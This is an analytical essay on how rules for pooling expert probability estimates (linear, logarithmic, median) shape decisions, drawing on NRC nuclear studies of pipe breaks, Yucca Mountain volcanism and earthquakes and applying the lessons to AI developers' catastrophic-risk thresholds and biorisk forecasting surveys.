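A forecasting platform could run a better test by asking thousands of short-term questions about unlikely events, such as whether a particular head of government will leave office this week, and accepting answers down to 0.001%. The questions would have to cover many countries and months so that one crisis didn't decide the result. The winning rule would still suit catastrophic AI risk only if AI experts disagree for reasons similar to the forecasters'. Forecasters who know how often leaders leave office could differ mainly through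 small errors of judgment, while AI experts may hold rival models of what the technology can do.

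## What have nuclear regulators done with such disagreements?

Regulators have to choose a pooling rule without thousands of resolved questions to test it on. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has combined conflicting expert estimates of very rare events involving burst pipes, volcanoes and earthquakes, and it has not always used the same rule. In the pipe study, the choice of rule affected the answer more than anything else the analysts tested. In the volcano study, all three rules would have led to the same decision, though one would have done so only narrowly.

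### How often do large reactor pipes break?

If a pipe in a reactor's cooling system breaks, the water that cools the fuel can drain away. US rules require emergency cooling that can cope with the sudden, complete break of the largest pipe. In the early 2000s the NRC considered relaxing this requirement for the largest breaks, if they were rare enough. None had happened, so the NRC asked a panel of experts how often to expect them. *Estimating Loss-of-Coolant Accident (LOCA) Frequencies Through the Elicitation Process* (Tregoning, Abramson and Scott, 2008), which nuclear engineers usually call NUREG-1829, reports the results.

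The twelve panelists came from reactor companies, consultancies, US national laboratories, the Swedish nuclear regulator and a German safety institute. People are bad at judging tiny frequencies directly, so the panelists compared each kind of failure with a reference case. In one case, US plants had four ruptured steam-generator tubes in 1,133 reactor-years, or about 3.5 per thousand reactor-years. For each comparison, a panelist gave a middle value, an upper bound with a 5% chance of being too low, and a lower bound with a 5% chance of being too high.

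The analysts used these answers to calculate every panelist's total frequency for each of six break sizes, then pooled the totals. Pooling the answers question by question would have mixed incompatible approaches, because panelists reasoned in different ways and skipped different questions.

Most panelists attributed pipe failures to welds, corrosion and metal fatigue, but their estimates differed by several orders of magnitude, and the disagreement grew with the size of the break. The table shows the pooled results for pressurized-water reactors, the more common of the two US types. Each figure is the geometric mean of the panelists' estimates, after an adjustment for overconfidence.

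| Size of break (at least) | Median, per year | Mean, per year | 95th percentile, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 inches | 3.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 6.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 7 inches | 3.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 6.1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 14 inches | 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 5.8 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 31 inches | 1.2 × 10⁻⁹ | 2.9 × 10⁻⁸ | 8.1 × 10⁻⁸ |

The table has three columns because each panelist gave a range of possible frequencies rather than a single frequency. The mean is the most relevant to a decision because it is the panelist's probability of a break in the coming year. For example, someone who is 90% sure that the frequency is one in a million and 10% sure that it is one in 10,000 should give a break next year a probability of about 1.1 in 100,000, which is eleven times their median.

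The analysts then varied their assumptions about the shape of each panelist's range, the links between different kinds of failure, overconfidence, and the pooling rule. The pooling rule had the largest effect. The geometric mean stayed close to the panel's median, while the two alternatives, an arithmetic mean and an average of the panelists' whole distributions, could give significantly higher means and 95th percentiles. The overconfidence adjustment raised the pooled mean for a 14-inch break only from 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ to 2.0 × 10⁻⁷.

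### The case for the geometric mean

The NRC study's main reason for using the geometric mean as its baseline is that a group estimate should lie near the middle of the group. When answers differ this much, the highest one or two dominate the arithmetic mean, and the study argues that the result can't fairly be called a group estimate. It assumes that individual panelists may be badly wrong but that the panel as a whole has no systematic bias. Its statistical model treats each answer as the true value multiplied by a random error whose logarithm averages zero. As the earlier comparison showed, these are the assumptions under which a geometric mean makes sense.

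The study also relies on evidence that the middle of a crowd's guesses is often close to the truth. In a training exercise, the panelists estimated statistics about chronic diseases, and their group estimates were more accurate than their individual ones. The study argues that this also applies to pipe breaks because the panelists had no direct experience of how often such rare failures happen, much like people guessing facts from an almanac. This is a reason to pool estimates but weak evidence for any particular pooling rule. Chronic diseases are not one-in-a-million events, and pipe experts who share a blind spot would all be wrong in the same direction.

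Earlier NRC studies had set some precedent by using the median when answers varied by several orders of magnitude. The study also cites a textbook by von Winterfeldt and Edwards that recommends averaging probabilities in general but prefers averaging log-odds when the probabilities are very low.

Finally, the geometric means roughly matched operating experience. For the smallest breaks in boiling-water reactors, the pooled mean was 6.5 × 10⁻⁴ per year and the observed rate was 5.5 × 10⁻⁴. For pressurized-water reactors, the pooled mean was about twice the observed rate. But this check was possible only for the smallest breaks, where the panelists disagreed least, so it can't show which rule works best for a 14-inch break.

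In one of the study's reference cases, a geometric mean was the wrong choice. An earlier project had estimated how often sudden cooling would crack right through the reactor vessel at three plants. Its adjusted figures were 3.6 × 10⁻¹¹, 7.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ and 4.8 × 10⁻⁹ per year, and the study gave panelists their geometric mean, 5.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. The argument about random errors applies only to several estimates of one quantity, but these figures differ at least partly because the plants differ. The expected number of failures per plant each year is the arithmetic mean, 1.9 × 10⁻⁹, almost four times as high.

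### What the reviewers said

Brothers (2005), in *Review for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission of the Draft NUREG Report*, supported the geometric mean for this panel but said that no rule suits every case. He noted that the argument for the arithmetic mean assumes the experts have equally relevant expertise, which may not have been true of this panel. Most of the outliers were high, so the geometric mean also stayed closer to the majority opinion. This last argument would not apply to a panel with an extremely low outlier.

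Brothers also warned that a rule chosen on theoretical grounds could produce overly cautious estimates and divert resources from better uses. This is a fair concern about the regulatory decision, but it isn't evidence about how often pipes break. A regulator who thinks a limit is too costly can change it without lowering the estimate.

The sharpest criticism came from George Apostolakis, who chaired the risk assessment subcommittee of the NRC's independent advisory committee. NRC's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards Reliability and PRA Subcommittee* (2007) is the transcript of the subcommittee's November 2007 meeting. Robert Tregoning, who co-wrote the study, told the meeting that the geometric mean suited the study's objectives because it was close to the panel's median. Apostolakis called this "really a tautology". He also pointed out that NUREG-1150, the NRC's major 1990 study of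 severe reactor accidents, had used the arithmetic mean, and suggested that the preference for something in the middle was a matter of aesthetics.

Apostolakis was right that closeness to the median can't by itself justify using the geometric mean. It shows that the geometric mean describes the panel's typical opinion, but the NRC needed to know how often pipes would break. The typical opinion matches that frequency only if the panel's errors cancel out in the way the study assumed.

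The study also treats uncertainty inconsistently, which neither reviewer raised. Suppose one panelist thinks a frequency is equally likely to be 10⁻⁸ or 10⁻⁶. That panelist's mean is 5.05 × 10⁻⁷. If two panelists are instead each certain of one of those values, the geometric mean of their answers is 10⁻⁷, about a fifth as much. The study therefore averages arithmetically when one person is unsure and geometrically when two people disagree, even if the evidence is the same. That is reasonable if disagreement between people is mostly random error, but not if they hold rival theories.

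### How the regulator allowed for the gap

The pipe study was meant to help the NRC set a "transition break size". Plants would have to meet the full requirements for breaks up to that size, but could use less strict assumptions for larger ones. The NRC's 2005 proposal started from breaks expected about once in 100,000 reactor-years. It set the transition size at about 14 inches for pressurized-water reactors and 20 inches for boiling-water reactors.

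Both sizes are well above the size at which the geometric mean falls to 10⁻⁵, which is between 3 and 7 inches for both reactor types. At 14 inches, the geometric mean for pressurized-water reactors is 2.0 × 10⁻⁷, so the arithmetic mean would have to be fifty times as large to reach the criterion. The margin is narrower for boiling-water reactors. Their geometric mean is 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ at 18 inches, the nearest size the panel considered, so an arithmetic mean about seven times as large would reach the criterion.

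Tregoning told the subcommittee that the staff who chose the transition size had allowed for all the variation between pooling rules. Apostolakis accepted this and explained to a new member that the staff had added margins beyond the most conservative estimate. The regulator therefore didn't have to decide which rule was right. But every extra inch of margin keeps strict requirements in place for breaks that may be extremely rare.

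For other uses, Tregoning and colleagues declined to recommend a single set of estimates. They published the alternatives and left each user to choose what suited the application. Publishing the alternatives shows openly how much the estimates depend on the pooling rule, but it also lets users see which rule favors them before they choose.

### Pooling means and pooling distributions

When experts give distributions instead of single numbers, a panel must decide what to pool as well as how to pool it. It can pool the experts' means, or pool their whole distributions and take the mean of the result.

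With linear pooling, both methods give the same mean. However, the percentiles of the averaged distribution, called a mixture, are not the averages of the experts' percentiles. If one expert in ten gives far higher estimates than the rest, that expert's distribution makes up the top 10% of the mixture, so the mixture's 95th percentile is roughly that expert's median.

With logarithmic pooling, the two methods can give very different means. Suppose one expert's median is 10⁻⁸ per year, with a 90% range extending a factor of 10 either way. Another's median is 10⁻⁶ per year, with a 90% range extending a factor of 100 either way. If both distributions are lognormal, the experts' means are 2.7 × 10⁻⁸ and 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ per year.

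| What the panel pools | Pooled mean, per year |
|---|---|
| Means or whole distributions, linearly | 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Means, geometrically | 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Whole distributions, logarithmically | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |

When a panel pools whole distributions logarithmically, a narrow distribution has more influence because it falls off quickly away from its center. Here, the first expert's range is half as wide on a logarithmic scale, so that expert has four times as much influence on the pooled median. This makes sense if the range is narrow because the expert knows more, but an overconfident expert would gain influence in the same way.

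For its baseline, the NRC's pipe study took the geometric mean of the panelists' means, then did the same separately for their medians, 5th percentiles and 95th percentiles. This avoids assumptions about the shape of the pooled distribution, but the four results may not fit any distribution that a panelist would recognize.

### Could a volcano reach the waste at Yucca Mountain?

The US Department of Energy planned to bury highly radioactive waste under Yucca Mountain, in a region of Nevada with several small, geologically young volcanoes. It needed to know how often rising magma would cut through the repository. *Probabilistic Volcanic Hazard Analysis for Yucca Mountain, Nevada* (Coppersmith and Perman, 1996) reports the answers of ten experts.

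The project team asked 22 earth scientists for nominations and received more than 70 names. It invited 17 people, and ten accepted. The ten experts attended four workshops, visited the volcanoes, and heard from scientists with competing theories. In a two-day interview, each expert then assigned probabilities to different models of where and when volcanoes form. Afterwards, the experts questioned one another's answers and could revise their own.

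For each combination of models, the team divided the region into one-kilometer squares. It multiplied the rate of volcanic events in each square by the chance that an event there would reach the repository, then added up the results. It then weighted each total by the expert's probability for that combination to get a distribution for the frequency. The table gives the means and 90% ranges, in events per billion years.

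| Expert | Mean | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Duffield | 1.6 | 0.087 to 4.3 |
| McBirney | 4.3 | 0.69 to 18 |
| Walker | 5.8 | 0.97 to 15 |
| Kuntz | 9.9 | 0.32 to 31 |
| Crowe | 11 | 0.74 to 35 |
| Carlson | 14 | 1.0 to 45 |
| Fisher | 18 | 3.4 to 41 |
| Sheridan | 18 | 2.9 to 47 |
| Hackett | 30 | 5.6 to 78 |
| Thompson | 33 | 7.2 to 74 |

The highest mean is about 21 times the lowest. Duffield's figures are low because he relied heavily on the most recent past and expected future volcanoes to form mainly in Crater Flat, the valley next to the mountain.

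The team averaged the ten distributions with equal weights, which gave a mean of 15 events per billion years, or 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ per year. It had aimed for equal weights from the start and designed the process to justify them. Every expert had the same data, had to evaluate rival theories instead of defending only one, and had to accept the others' interpretations as valid alternatives. Settling on equal weights in advance also meant that nobody could adjust them after seeing the results.

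Under rules that the NRC adopted in 2001, the repository's safety assessment could leave out any event with less than one chance in 10,000 of happening over 10,000 years. This cut-off equals a rate of 10 events per billion years. Four of the ten experts had mean estimates below it, and six had mean estimates above it.

The study reported only the equal-weight average, but the other two pools are easy to calculate from the ten published means.

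| Rule applied to the ten means | Events per billion years | Compared with the cut-off of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 14.6 | Above |
| Median | 12.5 | Above |
| Geometric mean | 10.7 | Just above |

All three rules would have kept volcanoes in the assessment, but the geometric mean was only 7% above the cut-off. It would have fallen below the cut-off if any one expert had halved their mean estimate. The arithmetic mean and the median would have stayed above it even if one expert had answered zero.

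The spread of the answers favors the arithmetic mean here, because much of the disagreement was about which models of volcanism to trust. The experts had already averaged arithmetically over the models they considered plausible, and averaging across experts in the same way treats a colleague's preferred model as one more possibility. Only about a third of the total variance came from differences between experts, and the rest came from each expert's stated uncertainty about their own answer.

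*Probabilistic Volcanic Hazard Analysis for Yucca Mountain, Nevada* also tested whether a different panel would have changed the result. The team pooled every subset of the ten experts, including all 252 groups of five. It also simulated a thousand new panels by drawing ten experts at random from the original ten, with repeats allowed. The mean varied relatively little among groups of more than five, and the team concluded that repeating the study was unlikely to give a significantly different answer. These tests show how much the result depends on which experts happened to be chosen, but they can't reveal a mistake that all ten shared.

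New evidence later moved the estimate more than a change of pooling rule would have. The Department of Energy commissioned an update after drilling into buried volcanic rock near the site. In 2008 the update put the mean at about 30 events per billion years, roughly double the original figure and further above the cut-off.

The ten published ranges also show how much the result for a real panel depends on whether one pools figures or distributions. The first row below is the study's own result, and the other two are calculated from the table of experts.

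| Method | 5th percentile | Mean | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average the whole distributions | 0.54 | 15 | 49 |
| Arithmetic mean of each figure | 2.3 | 15 | 39 |
| Geometric mean of each figure | 1.2 | 10.7 | 30 |

Averaging the distributions gives by far the widest range because it includes the disagreement between experts as well as each expert's uncertainty. Averaging the percentiles hides most of the disagreement. A reader of the second row would think that frequencies below 2.3 were very unlikely, although Duffield's mean was 1.6.

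### From median to mean earthquakes

The NRC also used the median in Regulatory Guide 1.165, its 1997 guidance on how strong an earthquake a new nuclear plant must withstand. The guidance was based on the level of shaking with a median annual probability of one in 100,000 of being exceeded. This was the median of the whole pooled distribution, including each expert's own uncertainty, rather than the median of one estimate per expert.

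The choice came from two large studies of earthquakes in the central and eastern United States. As Coppersmith and Perman describe, the Electric Power Research Institute put its experts in six teams, which met in workshops and reached agreed estimates. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory questioned its experts individually, without workshops. The two studies' medians were closer to each other than their means were, because a few high answers greatly raised the Livermore means. Using the median let the NRC set a standard that depended less on which study a company used.

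Regulatory Guide 1.208 switched to the mean in 2007. Its target is a mean annual frequency of one in 100,000 for the onset of significant structural damage, not for a given level of shaking. To calculate how often damage will occur, an engineer multiplies the frequency of each level of shaking by the chance that it would damage the plant, then adds up the results. Doing this with means gives the mean frequency of damage, provided the uncertainties in the two inputs are independent. Medians generally can't be combined this way because, as the earlier examples with kinds of catastrophe showed, the median of a sum generally isn't the sum of the medians.

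The change also shows that a numerical limit needs to specify which statistic it applies to. In the pipe study, the pooled frequency of a 14-inch break has a median of 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ and a mean of 2.0 × 10⁻⁷, so the median would meet a limit of 10⁻⁷ but the mean would exceed it.

### The NRC's current guidance

The NRC's *Guidance for Conducting Expert Elicitation in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking Activities*, published in 2024 as NUREG-2255, gives staff a ten-step process for any technical subject. Combining the experts' judgments is a separate step, for which the guidance discusses linear pooling, geometric pooling and consensus. It leaves more detailed advice on weighting experts for future work.

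Its ultimate objective is to represent the "center, body, and range" of the technical community's views, a phrase from the earthquake guidance that the Yucca Mountain team had followed. The pipe study was meant only to find the center of its panel's opinion. A geometric mean or a median can do that, but neither shows the range. An equal-weight average of whole distributions comes closer to the 2024 objective, because the result still includes the view of an expert far from the rest.

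## Can the rule decide whether an AI model crosses a risk threshold?

The nuclear regulator could compare its pooled figures with numerical limits, such as one pipe break in 100,000 reactor-years. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published no such limit for catastrophic risk from AI. Their thresholds describe what a model can do, so changing the pooling rule can't move a risk estimate above or below a published limit. The choice of rule can still affect where a company sets a capability threshold and whether the company concludes that a model has reached it.

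### Thresholds in current frameworks

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026, effective July 8) sets a threshold for AI systems that can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical or biological weapons. At that point, Anthropic thinks a developer should make a strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become "significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm" by using or stealing the model. "More likely" refers to a probability, but Anthropic gives no number for "significantly". Anthropic (2026) also now publishes Risk Reports, which it describes as quantifying risk across its deployed models. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead.

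OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels, High and Critical. In biology, a model is High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, and Critical if, for example, it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one. OpenAI won't release a High model until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The framework defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but it doesn't give a numerical limit for the acceptable probability of that harm.

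In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was revising this framework after its Astra model came close to the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, confirmed that Astra had reached that level. OpenAI again based this judgment on a capability. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

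Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* uses "critical capability levels", and in April 2026 the company added "tracked capability levels" in some domains. Google DeepMind (2025) also describes explicitly deciding whether a model's risk is acceptable. Its cybersecurity threshold is the closest to a calculation, because a model reaches it by helping with attacks enough to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". Applying this wording literally would require a probability, but Google DeepMind doesn't say how much expected harm counts as severe.

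*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model could meet OpenAI's High threshold for cybersecurity without meeting Google DeepMind's, because OpenAI's describes a capability and Google DeepMind's describes an outcome. Anthropic dropped cybersecurity as a category in February 2026, so it has no threshold to compare.

Lawmakers have also set numerical thresholds for harm, but not for its probability. California and New York define a catastrophic risk as a risk that an AI model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, companies define their own risk tiers by capability and may add risk estimates. The AI risk framework from NIST, the US standards agency, leaves each organization to decide how much risk to tolerate.

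OpenAI, for example, wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with the California law and the EU code. OpenAI says it estimates the probability and severity of harm from cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control over a model. But the framework's tiers describe capabilities, and none has a numerical cut-off for the probability.

### How a probability can still enter

A company could use a probability to set its capability threshold. Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung proposed something like this in 2024. As Anterola and colleagues describe the proposal, developers would use risk estimates to set these thresholds, but not to decide directly whether to release a model.

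Anterola and colleagues tried this for cyberattacks. For each type of attack, they multiplied the number of attempts per year by the chance of success and the damage per success, then subtracted the damage that would have happened without AI. They started from an estimate that cybercrime costs about $500 billion a year, with a 90% range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They concluded that a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview would add less than $1 billion a year in expected harm only if safeguards cut its exposure to about 1.5% of the level under open public access. This implies about $67 billion a year in added harm with open access. Most of the inputs are their own illustrative assumptions. For biological risk, they thought the evidence was too thin to support any number.

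In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, experts give a best guess and an interval for each part of a risk model at several levels of AI capability. A company can use the resulting risk estimates to find the capability at which the risk becomes unacceptable. If a different pooling rule doubled the estimated risk at every level, the company would have to set a lower capability threshold.

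*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates that AI with certain capabilities could raise the annual risk of an epidemic started by a lone attacker from 0.15% to 1.0%, adding about 12,000 expected deaths a year. Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the estimate, and their medians were similar. That supports the figure as a typical opinion, but the two groups could still differ on expected deaths, which depend heavily on the highest estimates.

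A company can also use a probability to decide whether a model has reached an existing threshold. OpenAI has treated some models as having crossed a threshold because it couldn't rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had. Someone then has to decide how unlikely a crossing must be to rule it out. Suppose five evaluators put the chance that a model has crossed at 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 50%, and the company rules out a crossing only if the pooled probability is 10% or lower. The linear pool is 13.6%, the logarithmic pool is 6.1% and the median is 5%, so the company would add the stronger safeguards only under linear pooling.

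### Forecasts of AI-enabled epidemics

The Forecasting Research Institute has run the most relevant surveys for testing how much the rule matters. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports median forecasts from the institute's 2022 tournament on threats to humanity. Superforecasters gave a 0.8% probability that engineered pathogens would cause a catastrophe killing at least a tenth of humanity, while biorisk experts gave 3%. For human extinction, the medians were 0.01% and 1%.

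If the two groups have equal weight, the linear pool of their extinction medians is 0.5% and the logarithmic pool is 0.1%. A single median of everyone's answers would mostly reflect the superforecasters, because 73 superforecasters and only seven biorisk experts completed the final survey. Bridget Williams, who wrote the analysis with the institute, cautions that these experts probably don't represent their field, since the institute recruited some of them through organizations that work on existential risk.

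Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled generalist forecasters to estimate the probability that people would cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people. Each participant then gave new probabilities, assuming that language models had reached certain capabilities and that governments and companies had adopted certain safeguards.

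| Assumption | Median expert's probability for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best of five teams of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make live influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, but AI companies prevent users from bypassing safeguards and the law requires DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders | 0.4% |

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* also reports that the generalist forecasters gave similar results. Of the experts, 78% had a doctorate and 59% had expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. Most participants didn't expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025. The 1.5% forecast was therefore much less hypothetical than the panel thought,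 although the participants might have given different forecasts if they had known how soon AI would match the virologists.

With a limit of 1% on the total annual risk, the panel's median would be below the limit without these AI capabilities and above it with them. The institute's summaries don't give the means or percentiles needed to compare the other rules. They do give a 95% confidence interval around each median, which shows how much the median might change with a different sample of similar experts, not how widely the experts' answers vary. For 46 people, such an interval runs roughly from the 16th-lowest answer to the 16th-highest, so it doesn't show how high the top 15 answers are, and those could make up most of the arithmetic mean.

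Researchers usually report medians because careless or extreme answers have little effect on them. That makes sense for a survey in which many people estimate tiny probabilities under more than a dozen scenarios. But the published figures would be the same whether the most worried expert said 5% or 50%.

### What the quartiles reveal

A later survey, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, allows a better comparison. Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists about a trial by the nonprofit Active Site. The trial gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Some had only the internet, while others also had language models.

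Before seeing the results, the forecasters also estimated the probability that people would accidentally or deliberately cause an outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did at least $1 trillion in damage. The median was 0.3%. A quarter of the answers were 0.005% or lower, and a quarter were 1% or higher.

These quartiles put the arithmetic mean between about 0.33% and 25%. The answers must be at least 0% in the lowest quarter, 0.005% in the next, 0.3% in the third and 1% in the highest, and these minimums average about 0.33%. The highest possible answers in the four quarters are 0.005%, 0.3%, 1% and 100%, which average about 25%.

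The true mean depends mostly on that top quarter. If its members averaged 2%, the mean of the whole panel would be between 0.58% and 0.83%. If they averaged 5%, it would be between 1.3% and 1.6%.

The logarithmic pool was probably below the median. The lower quartile is one-sixtieth of the median, but the upper quartile is only about three times the median, so low answers pull the average of the log-odds down more than high answers pull it up. Even if everyone in the bottom three quarters had given the highest answer possible for their quarter, the geometric mean of the top quarter would have to exceed 5% for the logarithmic pool to reach 0.3%.

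The table compares the estimate from each of the three rules with a limit of 0.3% a year. The limit is illustrative and applies to the total risk of a human-caused outbreak, including outbreaks unrelated to AI.

| Rule | Pool of the 77 forecasts | Compared with a limit of 0.3% |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | At least 0.33% | Above |
| Median | 0.3% | Exactly at the limit |
| Logarithmic | Probably below 0.3% | Probably below |

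The choice of rule could therefore decide the result for a real panel, and it could also move a capability threshold. Parry and colleagues asked how high the outbreak risk would be if a future trial found that AI helped more novices succeed. The median answer was 0.3% if 5% of the novices with AI completed the core tasks, 0.7% if 25% did and 1.3% if 50% did.

Suppose a company accepts a total outbreak risk of up to 1%. If it drew straight lines between these medians, it would set its capability threshold at a success rate of about 38%. If the arithmetic means were twice as high as the medians, the same limit would give a threshold of 15%. A model that enabled 25% of novices to succeed would then need extra safeguards under linear pooling but not under median pooling. The company's published policy would mention only the success rate, so readers might not learn that a pooling rule had helped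 to set the threshold.

### How the trial changed the forecasts

AI helped the novices less than most forecasters had expected. Of those with language models, 5.2% completed all three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. The median forecasts had been 27% and 12%, respectively. Superforecasters were the most accurate group and virologists the least.

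Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again, this time knowing the trial's results and one another's forecasts. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and the middle half of the answers covered a notably narrower range.

New evidence can therefore make the choice of rule less important. But the survey doesn't show how much of the convergence came from the trial and how much from forecasters copying one another. Only the trial evidence would justify more confidence in the pooled figure.

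The trial also provided a small track record that a panel could use to weight its experts. Parry and colleagues identified the 15 people who best predicted the trial's results across 12 questions. The median of their original estimates of the outbreak risk was 0.18%, so using only their answers would have lowered the panel's median by less than half. The panel would still have had to choose a rule. The group's quartiles were 0.01% and 0.725%, which imply an arithmetic mean of at least 0.24%, so a limit of 0.2% would lie between its median and its mean.

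### Pooling the risk that AI adds

The surveys asked about total risk, but a company deciding whether to release a model needs to know how much risk the model adds. Each expert can estimate the risk with and without the model. The difference equals the catastrophic-uplift probability (the probability that the model causes a catastrophe that would not otherwise have happened) only if the model never prevents a catastrophe. If it also helps defenders prevent some, the difference is smaller than that probability.

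A panel can pool the two sets of estimates and then subtract, or it can subtract for each expert and then pool the differences. Linear pooling gives the same answer either way, because the average of the differences is the difference between the averages. Logarithmic pooling does the same for odds ratios (the odds with AI divided by the odds without it), because the ratio of the pooled odds is the geometric mean of the experts' ratios. With medians, the order of the steps can change both the difference and the ratio, as an example with three experts shows.

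| | Risk without AI | Risk with AI | Increase (percentage points) | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert F | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1 | 2.0 |
| Expert G | 0.3% | 1.5% | 1.2 | 5.1 |
| Expert H | 1% | 1.1% | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| Linear pools | 0.47% | 0.93% | 0.47 | 2.0 |
| Logarithmic pools | 0.31% | 0.69% | 0.38 | 2.2 |
| Medians of the two risks | 0.3% | 1.1% | 0.8 | 3.7 |

Two of the three experts think AI adds 0.1 percentage points, so the median of the increases is 0.1. Subtracting the median risk without AI from the median risk with AI gives 0.8, because the first median is G's answer and the second is H's. If the company's limit on added risk were 0.3 points, the model would be under the limit by the first method and over it by the second, and the company could truthfully say it had used medians in either case.

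The same caution applies to the 2025 survey. The median rose fivefold, from 0.3% to 1.5%, but the typical expert may have expected a larger or smaller increase. Since the same people answered both questions, researchers with the individual answers could calculate each person's increase and report the median increase.

Logarithmic pooling can exaggerate an increase that all the experts agree on. Suppose one expert thinks AI raises the risk from 0.01% to 0.11%, and another thinks it raises it from 1% to 1.1%, so both estimate an increase of 0.1 percentage points. The logarithmic pool rises from 0.10% to 0.35%, an increase of 0.25 points. If the limit were an increase of 0.2 points, the pool would exceed it even though both experts' estimates were below it. Linear pooling gives the agreed increase of 0.1 points. If every expert thinks AI multiplies the risk by five, the linear pool also rises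 by a factor of five.

When experts disagree about the ratio, though, the linear pool mostly reflects those who think the risk was already high. If one expert thinks AI raises the risk tenfold, from 0.001% to 0.01%, and another thinks it raises it from 1% to 1.1%, the linear pool rises by only 11%, while the odds given by the logarithmic pool rise by a factor of 3.3. A company worried about the number of additional deaths should look at the difference in risk, and linear pooling is the natural choice for estimating it. A company that wants to know whether its model makes attacks several times easier should look at the ratio. Anthropic's phrase "significantly more likely" could refer to either the difference or the ratio.

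### Fixing the rule in advance

The simplest way to stop a company from picking whichever rule gives the result it wants is to have it choose the rule before it sees the experts' answers, as the Yucca Mountain team did with its equal weights. The company would also have to decide in advance on the experts' weights, the treatment of 0% answers, the list of outcomes, and whether to pool total risks or increases in risk, because leaving any of these open would let someone change the result later.

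Anterola and colleagues apply the same principle to capability tests. A model crosses their lowest cybersecurity threshold when it first completes a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. GPT-5.5 did so in two of ten attempts and Mythos Preview in six of ten. Testers would have to fix the number of attempts and the computing budget in advance, since models succeed more often with larger budgets.

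To avoid relying on one lucky run, Anterola and colleagues also require the lower end of the confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero. But with the type of interval they use, a single success always meets this condition. A model that succeeds 5% of the time would therefore have a 40% chance of crossing the threshold in ten attempts and a 92% chance in fifty. Anyone who could choose the number of attempts afterwards would have a lot of control over the result.

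Setting such details in advance is even more important if AI systems replace the experts. Jackson and colleagues report that participants in a workshop on AI risk modeling were interested in using language models as simulated experts, although some worried about the lack of evidence that this works. Real experts are scarce, but a company could run a simulated panel hundreds of times with slightly different instructions and publish only the run it liked. To prevent this, the company would need to fix the model, the instructions and the number of runs before starting.

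The main drawback of a fixed rule is that it may not suit the way the panel ends up disagreeing. A company might choose logarithmic pooling because it expects the experts' errors to be random, then learn from interviews that half the panel accepts an assumption that the other half rejects. It could promise in advance to use linear pooling in such a case, but someone would then have to judge whether the case had arisen. Experts who know the rule and the threshold can also adjust their answers to get the decision they want. The company could reduce this problem by giving the rule to an outside auditor and telling the panel only after everyone has answered.

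### Reporting all three pools

A company could instead publish the linear pool, the logarithmic pool and the median, along with every answer, anonymized. Readers could then see whether the choice of rule matters and recalculate the results with other weights or without the highest answer. If a panel is too small to protect its members' anonymity, publishing percentiles and the number of 0% answers would still help. Readers could tell from Parry and colleagues' quartiles that the panel's arithmetic mean was above its median, but they would have needed one more number to tell by how much.

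Full reporting takes little effort, but it doesn't settle what the company should do when some pooled estimates are above a limit and others are below it. People can quote whichever figure suits them, as they can with the NRC's alternative pipe-break estimates. A company can limit this by naming one rule in advance as the basis for its decision and publishing the results of the others for comparison.

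### Treating disagreement as a warning

If the pools fall on both sides of a limit, the company could postpone its decision and ask the experts which assumptions separate them, or pay for an experiment to test one of those assumptions. The second round of Parry and colleagues' survey suggests that this can narrow a disagreement, but the trial lasted eight weeks, and the new forecasts came three months after the old ones. A company that releases a new model every few months might have to delay one release by an entire cycle.

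The company would also need a deadline and a default decision. If the model is already in use and nothing changes during the inquiry, the company accepts the risk by default. If the company withholds the model until the pools agree, a single expert with a very high estimate may be able to block its release until the inquiry ends.

If the company chooses caution whenever the rules disagree, it is in effect using the highest of the three pools, which is the linear pool for the example panel. It would then sometimes withhold a useful model because one expert was badly mistaken. If it wants that much caution, it could openly choose linear pooling from the start or lower its limit.
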